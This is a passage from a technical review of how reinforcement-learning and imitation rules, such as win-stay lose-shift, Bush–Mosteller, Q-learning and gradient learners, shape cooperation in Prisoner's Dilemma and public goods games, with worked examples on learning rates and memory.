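| 1.5 | 2 | both defect | 2 | stay | 1.60 |

The players whose aspirations start at 4 cooperate from the second round on. Their aspirations rise towards 5 but never pass it, so mutual cooperation always satisfies them. Those whose aspirations start at 1.5 defect forever, and their aspirations rise towards 2.

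The speed of updating doesn't matter in this example because dissatisfied players switch at once. Now suppose that they switch with a probability of only one tenth of the shortfall, so a player who expected 4 and got 2 switches with probability 0.2. As long as both defect, their aspirations fall towards 2 and they become less likely to switch. Aspirations fall faster in players with a shorter memory (a higher α), so these players are more likely to get used to defection before trying anything else. If both start with aspirations of 4, the chance that neither ever switches is 42% at α = 0.5, 1.5% at α = 0.1 and practically zero at α = 0.01.

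A long memory also lets a player who always defects exploit the learner for longer. Against such a player, a win-stay, lose-shift learner whose aspiration starts at 4 alternates between defecting for 2 and cooperating for 0. Its average payoff is 1, so its aspiration eventually drops below 2 and it settles on defection. By then it has cooperated 6 times at α = 0.1, and about 55 times at α = 0.01. Until it settles, the defector averages 5 per round, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation.

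### Escaping defection by chance

Macy and Flache (2002), in *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, studied players whose aspirations are fixed and whose behaviour changes gradually. They used a version of the Bush–Mosteller rule, a model of learning from 1955. Each player has a probability of cooperating. After each round it calculates a stimulus

s = (r − A)/d,

where d is the largest possible gap between the aspiration and any payoff, so s lies between −1 and 1. If p is the probability of the action just taken, a satisfied player raises it by l·s·(1 − p), and a dissatisfied one lowers it by l·|s|·p. The rate l is a learning rate for behaviour. When l is low, each payoff changes the player's habits only a little and older payoffs keep more of their influence.

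Their main example was a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an aspiration of 2. The stimulus is then 1 for exploiting the other player, 0.5 for mutual cooperation, −0.5 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. If both players cooperate with probability p, the expected change in p is

l(1 − p)(1/2 − p − p²).

This is zero at p = (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.37. Below that level, dissatisfaction with mutual defection pushes the players towards cooperating, and above it exploitation pushes them back. On average they never get past 0.37, but a run of luck can take them further. If both cooperate at l = 0.5, each player's probability rises from 0.37 to 0.52, and after a second such round to 0.64. Every round of mutual cooperation makes the next more likely, until defection has almost disappeared. Macy and Flache called this escape "stochastic collusion".

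Players who learn slowly need a much longer run of luck to settle into cooperation. When each player cooperates with probability p = 0.37, the chance that an endless run of mutual cooperation starts in any given round is about 1 in 700 at a learning rate of l = 0.5 and below 1 in 10²¹ at l = 1/16. Players can also reach lasting cooperation through interrupted runs, but this helped slow learners little in the simulations reported in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008). In 1,000 simulations at l = 0.5, nearly all players were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. At l = 1/16, their probability of cooperating was still close to 0.37 after more than 2 million rounds.

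In larger groups, more players must happen to cooperate at the same time. If each player starts with a 0.37 probability of cooperating and mutual cooperation equally strengthens each player's habit, each extra player makes an unbroken run of mutual cooperation about 26 times less likely at a learning rate of l = 0.5. The chance of starting such a run in a given round is about 1 in 450,000 for four players and 1 in 140 trillion for ten.

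Cooperation also depends on the type of dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation pays more than exploiting someone, so the only reason to defect is fear of being exploited. In Chicken, being exploited is better than mutual defection, so the only reason to defect is the temptation to exploit a cooperator. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have both reasons. In *Learning and Framing in Social Exchange*, Flache and Macy (2006) simulated each of the three games 1,000 times for 250 rounds, again with an aspiration of 2 and fast learning. Mutual cooperation stabilised most readily in the Stag Hunt and least readily in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

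### Which outcomes last

Macy and Flache reported that in some experiments every run locked into mutual cooperation, even though under their rule a probability that starts between 0 and 1 never reaches 0 or 1, so defection always remains possible. Izquierdo and colleagues explained this by showing that the players may still never defect again. For example, if both start with a 0.9 probability of cooperating and the learning rate l is 0.5, there is a 44% chance that they cooperate in every round forever. If either does defect, they can later start another streak of cooperation that may last forever, and there is no limit to how many times they can do this.

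When aspirations are fixed, the long-run outcome depends on which combinations of moves satisfy both players. The results below are for the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and players who might initially either cooperate or defect.

| Aspiration | Outcomes that satisfy both | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 1 | mutual cooperation, mutual defection | one of the two, depending on the start and chance |
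| between 1 and 3 | mutual cooperation | mutual cooperation with certainty |
| between 3 and 4 | none | no settled outcome |

At aspirations between 1 and 3, the learning rate l affects only the waiting time. For slow learners, this wait can exceed the length of any realistic interaction, so at an aspiration of 2, behaviour near p = 0.37 is the better prediction for them. At aspirations between 0 and 1, l also affects which of the two outcomes the players reach. On average, exploitation strengthens defection more than mutual cooperation strengthens cooperation, so slow learners nearly always drift into mutual defection. Fast learners can settle into cooperation after a lucky run before this drift occurs.

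Occasional mistakes reduce cooperation among players with low aspirations. At an aspiration of 0.5 and l = 0.5, players who start with a 0.9 probability of cooperating end up in mutual cooperation about 70% of the time and in mutual defection about 30%. If they occasionally choose an action by accident, and such mistakes are rare, they eventually spend nearly all their time in mutual defection. A single mistaken defection is enough to pull them away from cooperation because it gives the defector 4 and the other player nothing, whereas a single mistaken act of cooperation only strengthens the other player's habit of defecting. Xu and Zhao found the same asymmetry in Q-learners without move memory.

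Players with an aspiration of 2 are dissatisfied with mutual defection, so mistakes interrupt cooperation but can't make mutual defection permanent. Izquierdo and colleagues found that, with one mistake per 1,000 moves, players with a learning rate of l = 0.5 soon returned to cooperating after a lone defection, while players with l = 0.25 usually took many rounds. Recovery is therefore slower when players' habits have a longer memory, although a longer memory in their aspirations can help them leave defection.

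### Aspirations that follow experience

Setting a fixed aspiration in the right range assumes that much of the problem is already solved, since players who don't know the payoffs can't know what to aim for. They could learn the standard from experience, but Macy and Flache found that this made cooperation less stable and defection more stable.

In the 2006 simulations by Flache and Macy, aspirations moved towards recent average payoffs, and players learned quickly. Over 500 rounds, pairs reached mutual cooperation, lost it and found it again, with the shortest cooperative periods in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who have cooperated for a long time expect the payoff they are getting, so it no longer strengthens the habit. With payoffs of 8, 5, 2 and 0, a player with an aspiration of 5 who exploits its partner once raises its aspiration to 5.3 at α = 0.1, and is then disappointed by the 5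 it gets from mutual cooperation. After a long period of mutual defection, players expect so little that its payoff no longer disappoints them. Cooperation recovers because a chance round of it is a large reward by comparison, but recovery is difficult if players learn slowly.

In 1998, Karandikar, Mookherjee, Ray and Vega-Redondo proved a result more favourable to cooperation. Their players switch actions only when their payoff falls below their aspiration, with a probability that grows with the shortfall but stays below 1. Rare random shocks also disturb the aspirations, which can represent lapses of memory or new players taking over. If aspirations update slowly enough and shocks are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time in a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma.

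The payoffs of 8, 5, 2 and 0 show why slow updating helps. Two habitual defectors have aspirations near 2, so a small upward shock makes defection unsatisfactory and they start switching. While both aspirations are between 2 and 5, only mutual cooperation satisfies both players, and slow updating gives them time to find it before their aspirations fall. A shock can also raise the aspirations of two habitual cooperators above 5. But no other combination of moves pays more than 4 on average, so their aspirations fall until mutual cooperation satisfies them again.

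This theorem does not apply to Macy and Flache's players. As Izquierdo and colleagues point out, it depends on inertia, a bias towards repeating the last action, which the Bush–Mosteller version lacks. The theorem also describes behaviour after an unlimited time, while the simulations with moving aspirations lasted 500 rounds. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to say in general whether an adaptive standard helps, because that depends on how fast the standard moves compared with behaviour.

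Aspirations can also come from others' payoffs. Dixon (2000) modelled an economy with many markets, in which firms aspire to earn the average profit of the whole economy. Firms in a highly competitive market earn less than this and keep trying other strategies, so over time every market moves towards collusion. This standard doesn't fall when a single pair of firms does badly, but using it requires firms to know more than their own payoffs.

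Some spatial models also give players more information than payoff-based learners have. In *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, dissatisfied players try to copy a neighbour. Cooperation became almost universal at intermediate aspirations, but very high aspirations removed the benefit. In *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in spatial prisoner’s dilemma game*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2021) let aspirations depend on a player's own payoff and found that the outcome depended on the initial aspirations.

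### Larger groups

*Learning to Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (Stimpson and Goodrich, 2003) applies the rule with slowly changing aspirations to games with many players. Its "multi-agent social dilemma" extends the incentives of the Prisoner's Dilemma to any number of players and more than two actions. Each agent repeats an action if the payoff meets its aspiration and otherwise picks at random. Its aspiration follows a weighted average of its payoffs. When all agents used the rule, they usually reached an efficient outcome, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. Against selfish agents, they ended up defecting, which is the equilibrium of the one-round game.

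When initial aspirations are high, learners first seek outcomes with high payoffs and gradually accept worse ones. In the public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 1.6, the outcomes that satisfy everyone depend on the aspiration level.

| Aspiration of all four players | Number of contributors that satisfies everyone |
|---|---|
| between 1.2 and 1.6 | 4 |
| between 1.0 and 1.2 | 3 or 4 |
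| between 0.8 and 1.0 | 0, 3 or 4 |

If aspirations fall below 1.2 too early, the group may settle with one permanent free-rider, and if they fall below 1.0, it may settle with no contributions. If aspirations stayed at 1.5 and dissatisfied players chose either action with equal probability, a group starting from no contributions would need about 31 rounds on average to reach full contribution. With an updating rate of α = 0.1, aspirations would change a lot in that time, so the group might settle for less. At α = 0.01, they would change much more slowly. Larger groups need even slower updating, because ten players choosing at random all contribute in only one of 1,024 rounds on average.

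Having many neighbours also makes cooperation harder for Bush–Mosteller learners. In the simulations of the donation game in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, network structure promoted cooperation only when the benefit-to-cost ratio was large compared with the number of neighbours. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* that the same family of models can reproduce some of what people do in group experiments.

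### A rule that finds the highest total payoff

Marden, Young and Pao (2014), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, proved a much stronger guarantee for a rule that doesn't average payoffs at all. Each agent remembers one benchmark action, one benchmark payoff and a mood, which is either content or discontent. Payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, so the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs become 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The rule has a small noise parameter ε and a constant c that is at least the number of players. Each round goes as follows:

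1. A content agent plays its benchmark action, except that with probability ε^c it experiments with another one. A discontent agent picks any action at random.
2. The agent receives a payoff u. If it was content and both its action and payoff match its benchmarks, nothing changes.
3. Otherwise, the agent takes its latest action and payoff as the new benchmarks. It becomes content with probability ε^(1 − u) and discontent with the remaining probability.

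At ε = 0.01, an agent accepts a payoff of 0.8 with probability 40%, 0.5 with 10%, 0.2 with 2.5% and 0 with 1%. A group settles only if everyone accepts, so the probabilities multiply. For two players with payoffs u₁ and u₂, the probability that both accept is ε^(2 − (u₁ + u₂)), which depends only on the sum of their payoffs. It is 1% for mutual cooperation, 0.4% when one player exploits the other and 0.06% for mutual defection. Once settled, each arrangement lasts about equally long, until an agent experiments and changes another agent's payoff.

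According to the theorem, as ε approaches zero, the agents spend nearly all their time content with an arrangement that has the highest total payoff, even if it isn't an equilibrium of the one-round game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, that arrangement is mutual cooperation if 2R > T + S, and one agent exploiting the other if T + S > 2R.

The proof requires the agents to be interdependent. However they are divided into two groups, each group must always be able to change the payoff of someone in the other by changing its own actions. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game both meet this condition. It fails if a factory pollutes a river used by a fishery downstream and nothing the fishery does affects the factory. The fishery may be discontent forever, but its random behaviour never changes the factory's payoff, so the factory has no reason to stop polluting. The same actions must also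 always produce exactly the same payoffs. If payoffs vary at random, an agent's payoff keeps departing from its benchmark and the agent keeps becoming discontent even though nobody has changed their action.

The larger practical problem is time. For the Prisoner's Dilemma above with c = 2, the rule gives approximately these results.

| ε | Share of time in mutual cooperation | Average duration of a settled arrangement |
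|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 5,000 rounds |
| 0.0001 | 77% | 50 million rounds |
| 0.000001 | 89% | 500 billion rounds |

With less noise, the agents choose better arrangements on average, but they stay far longer in any bad one they settle into. Since c has to grow with the number of players, large groups take even longer to leave. In the four-player public goods game, a settled arrangement lasts about 25 million rounds at ε = 0.01 and c = 4.

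The theorem also assumes that everyone follows the rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains nothing by ignoring the rule and always defecting, because the other player's payoff then depends only on its own choice, and it mostly settles on defection. With payoffs of 8, 5, 2 and 0 and ε = 0.01, the defector earns about 3.7 per round, compared with about 4.4 for following the rule.

In the public goods game, however, a player can gain by free-riding. If one player never contributes, the theorem still applies to the other three, who maximise their combined payoff. A contribution of 1 returns 0.4 to each of them, or 1.2 in all, so they keep contributing. As ε approaches zero, they earn 1.2 each and the free-rider earns 2.2, more than the 1.6 it would get by contributing. The others would stop only if a second player also never contributed, because a contribution would then return a total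 of 0.8 to the two who still follow the rule.

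## Simulations of agents that learn action values from their own payoffs

Most theorems on Q-learning apply to very small learning rates, very rare exploration or endless play. Simulations can cover the whole range of the learning rate α and include thousands of players. In many of them, learners with a long memory of past rewards cooperate more, mainly when they can also see past moves and give future rewards a high weight. But α sets both how long a learner remembers and how fast it changes, and few of these studies can separate the effects of the two on cooperation.

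### Two Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, simulated two Q-learners whose state is the pair of moves from the last round. The learners play a donation game in which cooperating costs a player 0.2 and gives the other 1.2, so mutual cooperation pays each player 1 and mutual defection pays 0. Each learner has its own table of estimates, which start near zero, and picks a random action in 1% of rounds. For each combination of α and γ, Ding and colleagues ran 50 simulations, discarded the first 4 million rounds and averaged over 6 million later ones.

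| α | γ | What the two learners do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | cooperate nearly always; after a lone defection, both defect once and then return to cooperation |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | mix mutual cooperation with mutual defection; an exploited player often keeps cooperating |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | defect nearly always |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | mostly defect, with frequent returns to mutual cooperation that don't last |

The behaviour in the top row is win-stay, lose-shift, and it depends on both settings. As in Bertrand and colleagues' game, γ must be high enough for the loss after a defection to outweigh the gain. At γ = 0.9, endless mutual cooperation is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and defecting once is worth 1.2 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.3, so cooperating is worth 0.7 more. At γ = 0.1, the values are 1.11 and 1.21, so defecting is worth more.

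A low α makes an accidental defection less likely to reverse this lead. Suppose that, after mutual cooperation, both learners value cooperating at 10 and defecting at 9.3, and one of them defects while exploring. The other gets −0.2, then 0, then cooperation again, worth 7.9 in all. Its estimate for cooperating drops to 9.79 at α = 0.1, which is still above 9.3. At α = 0.5 it drops to 8.95, and the learner now prefers to defect. A single accidental defection reverses the preference at any α above 1/3. At α = 0.1 it takes four in quick succession, but the partner defects by accident only about once in 200 rounds, and the cooperation in between restores most of the estimate.

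Ding and colleagues explain the edge of the cooperative region differently. Near it, exploited players often go on cooperating instead of retaliating. Ding and colleagues call this tolerance and regard it as a warning that cooperation is about to fail. For a player who has just been exploited, retaliating and then returning to cooperation is worth γ/(1 − γ). Tolerating a partner who defects every other round is worth (1 − 0.2γ)/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9 these come to 9 and 4.3, so retaliation is far better, but below γ ≈ 0.57 tolerance is better. (The solution in the paper has a sign error and would give 0.48.)

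They derive an upper limit on α of 0.2/(1.2 − γ²), or 0.51 at γ = 0.9. Above this rate, a single unexpected retaliation makes an exploiter go back to cooperating. The formula fits the simulated boundary, but the reasoning seems incomplete. An exploiter that gives up sooner should make cooperation more stable, but in the simulations cooperation fails above the limit. A more likely explanation is that a learner that abandons exploitation after one bad round will abandon cooperation just as easily.

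### How settled the map is

Meylahn and Schäfer's rule of thumb, which doesn't depend on α, puts the threshold for these payoffs at γ ≈ 0.4. This conflicts with the map less than it seems to, because they tested the rule only at learning rates from 0.1 to 0.2, while Ding and colleagues went up to 1.

Run length is a bigger concern. Because learners with a low α and ε can take more than 200 million rounds to settle, Meylahn and Schäfer kept both at 0.1 or more in their main simulations. At lower values, runs that started from different initial estimates often still differed at the end. The two-learner map uses ε = 0.01 after a warm-up at 0.1, and its runs last little more than 10 million rounds. The cooperation it shows at low α may therefore be partly due to the initial estimates, which were near zero.

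Average cooperation rates can also mislead. In a further experiment, Ding and colleagues ran the simulation 2,000 times, switching exploration off after 200 million rounds in each run. Nearly every run then settled into one short pattern: mutual cooperation, mutual defection, alternation between the two, or one player exploiting the other every second round. As the temptation to defect grew, more runs ended in mutual defection and fewer in mutual cooperation. An average cooperation rate of 50% across such runs can mean that half the pairs always cooperate and half never do.

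Later simulations mostly agree with the map that a low α and a high γ favour cooperation. Zheng and colleagues repeat this result in their 2026 review and report that it also holds for contributions in a public goods game. Three studies from the same year add reputations, so that players gain from having cooperated before. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) varies α and γ from 0.1 to 0.9 and finds the most cooperation at low α and high γ, although cooperation stays high across that range under its full mechanism. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), raising α at γ = 0.9 weakens cooperation. The exception is *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026), where cooperation peaks at an intermediate γ because learners who weight the distant future too heavily neglect the immediate advantage of a good reputation.

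### A large population that cycles

Two Q-learners without move memory spend nearly all their time in mutual defection if they explore rarely enough. In *The Emergence of Cooperation in the well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma*, Di, Guan and colleagues (2024) simulate 10,000 similar learners in one population where any two can meet. Each learner keeps a running average of the payoffs from each action, uses ε-greedy exploration, has no move memory, and ignores future payoffs (γ = 0). In the main version, every learner plays all the others each round and learns from its average payoff.

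Cooperation neither took over nor died out. It rose and fell in cycles, and the one that Di and colleagues examined most closely lasted about 100 rounds:

1. By chance, 72% of the players cooperate in the same round. Payoffs jump, and each player credits the action it has just taken. For most of them that is cooperation.
2. Cooperators now update their estimate for cooperating almost every round, but their estimate for defecting only when they explore. Defection pays more, yet their estimate for it starts low and rises one trial at a time.
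3. Players who have explored most discover the advantage and switch. Every switch lowers everyone's payoff, including the payoff from defecting, and the remaining cooperators soon follow.
4. With few cooperators left, both actions pay little. Whichever action a player takes disappoints it, the estimate drops below the other one, and the player swaps. Players keep alternating until most of them happen to swap to cooperation in the same round.

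A longer reward memory should prolong the second stage, as it prolongs cooperation between two Q-learners without move memory. Suppose the payoff is 1.1 for exploiting a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 otherwise. If the share of cooperators stays steady and a cooperator's estimate for defecting starts at zero, it must try defecting 4 times to learn that defecting has the higher payoff when α = 0.5, and 23 times when α = 0.1, the longer memory.

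The return of cooperation is harder to explain. Di and colleagues' equations for an average player match the simulation through the collapse, but then predict that cooperation disappears. It returns only because thousands of players swap actions at the same moment, which an average can't capture. All players in the model update together, and players who acted at different times might never swap together. The equations also assume that a lone cooperator earns no less than a defector among defectors. If a lone cooperator earns less, players have a reason to settle on defection in the fourth stage, though Di and colleagues also report substantial cooperation for some payoffs of this kind.

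Cooperation also depended on how many random opponents each player met per round. With only a few, it stayed near zero, and above a threshold number the cycles began. When a player has few opponents, its payoff depends on whom it happens to meet, so a surge of cooperation doesn't raise everyone's estimates together. This noise therefore works against cooperation here, although in a steady group it would hide the gain from free-riding.

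### Group size, dilemma strength and what players can see

Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, placed 2,500 learners on a grid. Each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with k neighbours, and its state was the number of those neighbours who had cooperated in the last round. The temptation was half as strong as in Ding and colleagues' game. The learners used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 and played for 2 million rounds. Cooperation was highest at k = 3. In a network where a few players have very many neighbours, cooperation was highest among players with four neighbours, and the best-connected players almost never cooperated.

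In Ku and colleagues' grid, players with a single neighbour cooperated only when exploring. Ding and colleagues' pairs cooperated nearly all the time, even though they had the same α and γ and a stronger temptation to defect. The difference is probably due to what the learners can see. A learner that sees only its neighbour's last move can't distinguish mutual defection from being exploited, and win-stay, lose-shift requires cooperation after the first and defection after the second. Each player in the grid also draws its own neighbours, so the neighbour it watches may be responding to another player.

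With 12 neighbours, a player has 13 situations to learn about, and those with many cooperators hardly ever occur. With this many neighbours, players cooperated for about one round at a time before defecting again. Even at k = 3, they cooperated for about 6 rounds and then defected for about 15, so they cooperated in less than a third of rounds.

Raising the learning rate α reduced cooperation among players with few neighbours but increased it among players with many. Ku and colleagues attribute this to how often a learner meets each situation. With few neighbours, it meets every situation often, so it can learn slowly and benefits from retaining what it has learned. With many, some situations are so rare that it needs to learn quickly from each encounter. Foresight (γ) had a stronger effect than α, and at γ = 0.7 or below there was almost no cooperation, whatever the number of neighbours.

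In public goods games, researchers usually vary the strength of the dilemma by changing the multiplier. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) places 10,000 players on a grid in groups of five, again with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Players start to contribute when the multiplier exceeds about 3.29, where each unit contributed returns 0.66 to the contributor. If players may also opt out of the game, the threshold falls to about 2.02, where each unit returns 0.40. According to Zheng and colleagues, players who copy successful neighbours need a higher multiplier than Q-learners do.

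*Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024) found that α and γ had the opposite effect. Five players could each pay 1 to give everyone in the group, including themselves, 0.9. Contributing lowered a player's own payoff by only 0.1, while the other four players' contributions could raise it by up to 3.6. The learners had a single state, so they couldn't respond to earlier moves, and they used Boltzmann exploration with a temperature of 0.5. After 500 rounds, contributions averaged 85% over 100 runs when α was high and γ was low.

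Players with accurate estimates would have contributed far less. A gap of 0.1 at this temperature means contributing about 45% of the time, so the rest must come from errors in the estimates. A player in a group that happens to be contributing earns a lot and credits its own contribution, much as in the first stage of Di and colleagues' cycle, and a high α makes that credit large at once. A high γ inflates the estimate for whichever action a learner has tried most, which may lock it into an early choice. In Ding and colleagues' game, accurate learners discover that defection brings retaliation, but Mintz and Fu's players can't retaliate, so accurate learners there can discover only that free-riding earns more. It is unclear whether the contributions would last much beyond 500 rounds.

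The effect of exploration also varies. In Mintz and Fu's simulations, raising the temperature first increased contributions, then moved them towards 50% as choices became random. *Directional learning and the provisioning of public goods* (2015) studies players who raise or lower their probability of contributing. Any amount of exploration moved them from zero contributions to a stable mixture, but more exploration raised the average only slightly. In Ding and colleagues' pairs, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, exploration increased cooperation when the temptation to defect was weak and reduced it when the temptation was stronger.

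### Populations that learn at different speeds

All the learners in these simulations had the same learning rate. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, let it vary. Their 2,500 players meet in a repeated donation game with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5. Each player has a reactive strategy with two probabilities. Reciprocity, p, is the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and forgiveness, q, is the chance of cooperating after the other player defected. At every step, each player works out its average payoff against the whole population and moves p and q in the direction that raises this payoff fastest. The player's learning rate, η, determines how far p and q move.

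When every player had a rate of η = 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection, with payoffs near zero. When Wolfe and Plotkin drew the players' rates evenly from 0.01 to 0.39, which keeps the average at 0.2, the population ended close to generous tit-for-tat. Players then almost always returned cooperation, forgave about half of all defections and earned nearly 0.5 per round, close to the maximum for the group.

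The difference p − q measures how strongly a partner responds to what a player does. One extra cooperative move loses the player 0.5 and gains p − q in return, so cooperating more raises the player's payoff only against partners for whom p − q exceeds 0.5. Strategies start at random, so the average difference is zero and everyone drifts towards defection. Fast learners lose both reciprocity (p) and forgiveness (q). Slow learners' strategies have barely changed by the time most others defect. From then on, p hardly affects their payoff, because it matters only after a partner has cooperated, which is now rare. Slow learners therefore keep most of their reciprocity but continue to lose forgiveness.

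The population thus reaches a stage where nobody forgives but some players still return cooperation. If there are enough of them, everyone gains by becoming more reciprocal, and the population moves towards tit-for-tat. Forgiving then becomes beneficial too, and forgiveness increases until p − q has fallen to 0.5, where cooperating more does not change a player's payoff. With equal rates, the reciprocal players become less reciprocal along with the rest while p still matters, and too little reciprocity remains.

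Wolfe and Plotkin tested this by changing the rates at the unforgiving stage. Populations that had reached this stage with varied rates still ended in cooperation after all players switched to one low rate, while those that had reached it with equal rates still ended in defection after switching to varied rates. The outcome therefore depends on the reciprocity that survives the initial decline. Varied rates also helped populations recover from random disturbances to generous tit-for-tat. Populations with varied rates regained full reciprocity in all 500 simulations, while those with equal rates never did.

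These are gradient learners, which calculate the best direction to change their strategy exactly from everyone's current strategy. They keep no record of past payoffs, so η is a step size and not a measure of memory. A slow learner holds on to its old strategy without remembering what it earned. Payoff-based learners would have to estimate the direction from noisy payoffs, which might make cooperation more or less likely. Wolfe and Plotkin found that small random errors in the updates could lead even a population with equal learning rates to cooperation, but not an isolated pair. With 1,000 players, nearly every run at a given setting ended the same way, while with 10 players some runs ended in cooperation and others didn't.

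Unequal learning rates can also lower payoffs. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026), 448 permanent contributors and 192 permanent free-riders use Q-learning to decide where to move on a ring of 64 locations. Their combined payoff was 2,199 when they moved at random, 1,977 when both types learned at α = 0.05, and 1,599 when the free-riders learned at a quarter of that rate. The contributors crowded together around the resource they produced, and the crowding reduced their payoffs by more than the location raised them. These players can't change whether they contribute, so the result concerns welfare, not cooperation. Some of the movement patterns also changed with further training.

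### Choosing partners from experience alone

Learners that can choose their partners can avoid defectors only if they know who the defectors are. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 agents playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In each round, every agent picks a partner, who can't refuse, and both then decide how to play. Each agent remembers only the last move every other agent made against it. It uses this record to choose partners with a small neural network and to choose moves with ordinary Q-learning (α = 0.005).

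In simulations by Leung and colleagues, agents at first learned only from their own experience, and only the agent that chose a partner learned from that choice. Fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. The figure rose above 40% when the chosen partner also updated its estimates for choosing partners. It exceeded 90% after they added a random observer to each game who saw and remembered both moves.

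Agents relying on their own experience mostly returned to partners they already knew. They played with about 1.5 different partners per training episode, compared with 4.3 when there were observers. Their records of everyone else became outdated, so an agent whose usual partner turned to defection had little current information for choosing another. Defectors also found the unconditional cooperators and exploited them. With observers, more agents knew a defector's last move, so tit-for-tat players could defect against it even at a first meeting. Tit-for-tat then spread, and defection stopped being advantageous. In a population of 50, one observer per game gave about 85% mutual cooperation, and two brought it back above 90%.

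The researchers lengthened the agents' memory of past moves without changing the learning rate α. Setting α to 0.01 had a separate effect. The agents learned faster, but mutual cooperation stayed below 80% because more of them became unconditional cooperators, who are easy to exploit.

### Separating memory from speed

Ku and colleagues' results show that the two effects of a low α, longer memory and slower change, can have opposite effects on cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin's results show that the speed of change alone can determine whether agents defect or cooperate. The map for two Q-learners can't show whether longer memory or slower change sustains win-stay, lose-shift.

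Learners that update in batches could separate the effect of reward memory from that of learning speed. Each learner would keep its strategy fixed for a block of, say, 1,000 rounds. It would then average n of the payoffs it received for each action in each situation and raise the probability of the better action by a fixed step η. Researchers could vary the memory, n, while holding the speed, η, constant, or the reverse. Memory is responsible if cooperation rises with n at a fixed η, and speed is responsible if cooperation rises only as η falls. Including payoffs from earlier blocks in the average would show how much harm outdated payoffs do. The 2022 simulations of intrinsic fluctuations already used batched Q-learners, so the method needs little new development.

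Researchers should start half of the runs from general cooperation and half from general defection, and report every run's outcome as well as the average. If the two halves still differ at the end, the gap between them directly measures lock-in over that length of play.

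## Evolutionary models: remembering payoffs and remembering moves

The length of memory is easier to separate from the speed of learning in evolutionary models than in Q-learning. A player follows one strategy for a while, then either keeps it or copies another player's. Researchers can change how many payoffs enter that decision without changing how often players decide. They can also change how many past moves a strategy responds to, so they can study reward memory and move memory in the same kind of model.

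### Copying whoever does better

In the most common version, a randomly chosen "learner" compares its payoff π_L with the payoff π_R of a "role model". It adopts the role model's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(π_R − π_L))).

The selection strength β sets how strongly payoff differences affect copying. If the payoffs are equal, the learner copies the role model with probability 50%. If the role model's payoff is higher by 1, the probability is 73% at β = 1 and 99.995% at β = 10. In most models, a player also occasionally switches to a random strategy, which biologists call a mutation.

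These agents see another player's payoff and can copy its strategy, so they are not pure payoff-based learners. Zheng and colleagues make the same distinction between imitators, who compare themselves with their neighbours, and reinforcement learners, who rely on their own outcomes. An imitator can copy a successful cooperator without having tried cooperation itself, so outdated estimates can't trap it as they can trap a Q-learner. But if everyone defects, there is no cooperator to copy, so without mutations universal defection is an absorbing state.

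### A longer record of payoffs on a lattice

*Knowing the past improves cooperation in the future* (Danku, Perc and Szolnoki, 2019) places players on a square lattice, where each plays with its four nearest neighbours. A player always cooperates or always defects until it copies a neighbour, so it has no memory of past moves. Mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0, and the selection strength is equivalent to β = 10.

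In the first version of the model, players compare weighted averages of their current and past payoffs. A payoff from m rounds ago has w^m times the weight of the current one, and players ignore payoffs whose relative weight is below 0.01. Danku and colleagues call w "α", but it corresponds to 1 − α in the running average, where α is the learning rate. A high w therefore means a long reward memory.

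| w | Past rounds included | Weight of the current payoff | Final state at T = 1.3, S = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 50% | everyone defects |
| 0.9 | 43 | 10% | everyone cooperates |

Both runs started with a round cluster of cooperators surrounded by defectors. The cluster was smaller in the run with w = 0.9, but it still took over the whole lattice. Danku and colleagues also started from random mixtures and varied T and S over a wide range. Cooperation increased as w rose from 0 to 0.95, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The results were similar on random and small-world networks.

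Memory helps here because it slows defectors who invade a cluster. Suppose a block of cooperators borders a block of defectors along a diagonal line. Every player on the line has two cooperating and two defecting neighbours, so a cooperator earns 2 × 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.8 per round and a defector earns 2 × 1.3 = 2.6. If only the current payoff counted, the cooperator would almost certainly copy the defector. But suppose that until now both had only neighbours of their own kind, so the cooperator earned 4 per round and the defector 0. The defector's average then overtakes the cooperator's after 3 rounds at w = 0.5, but only after 17 rounds at w = 0.9. Until then, the defector is more likely to switch than the cooperator.

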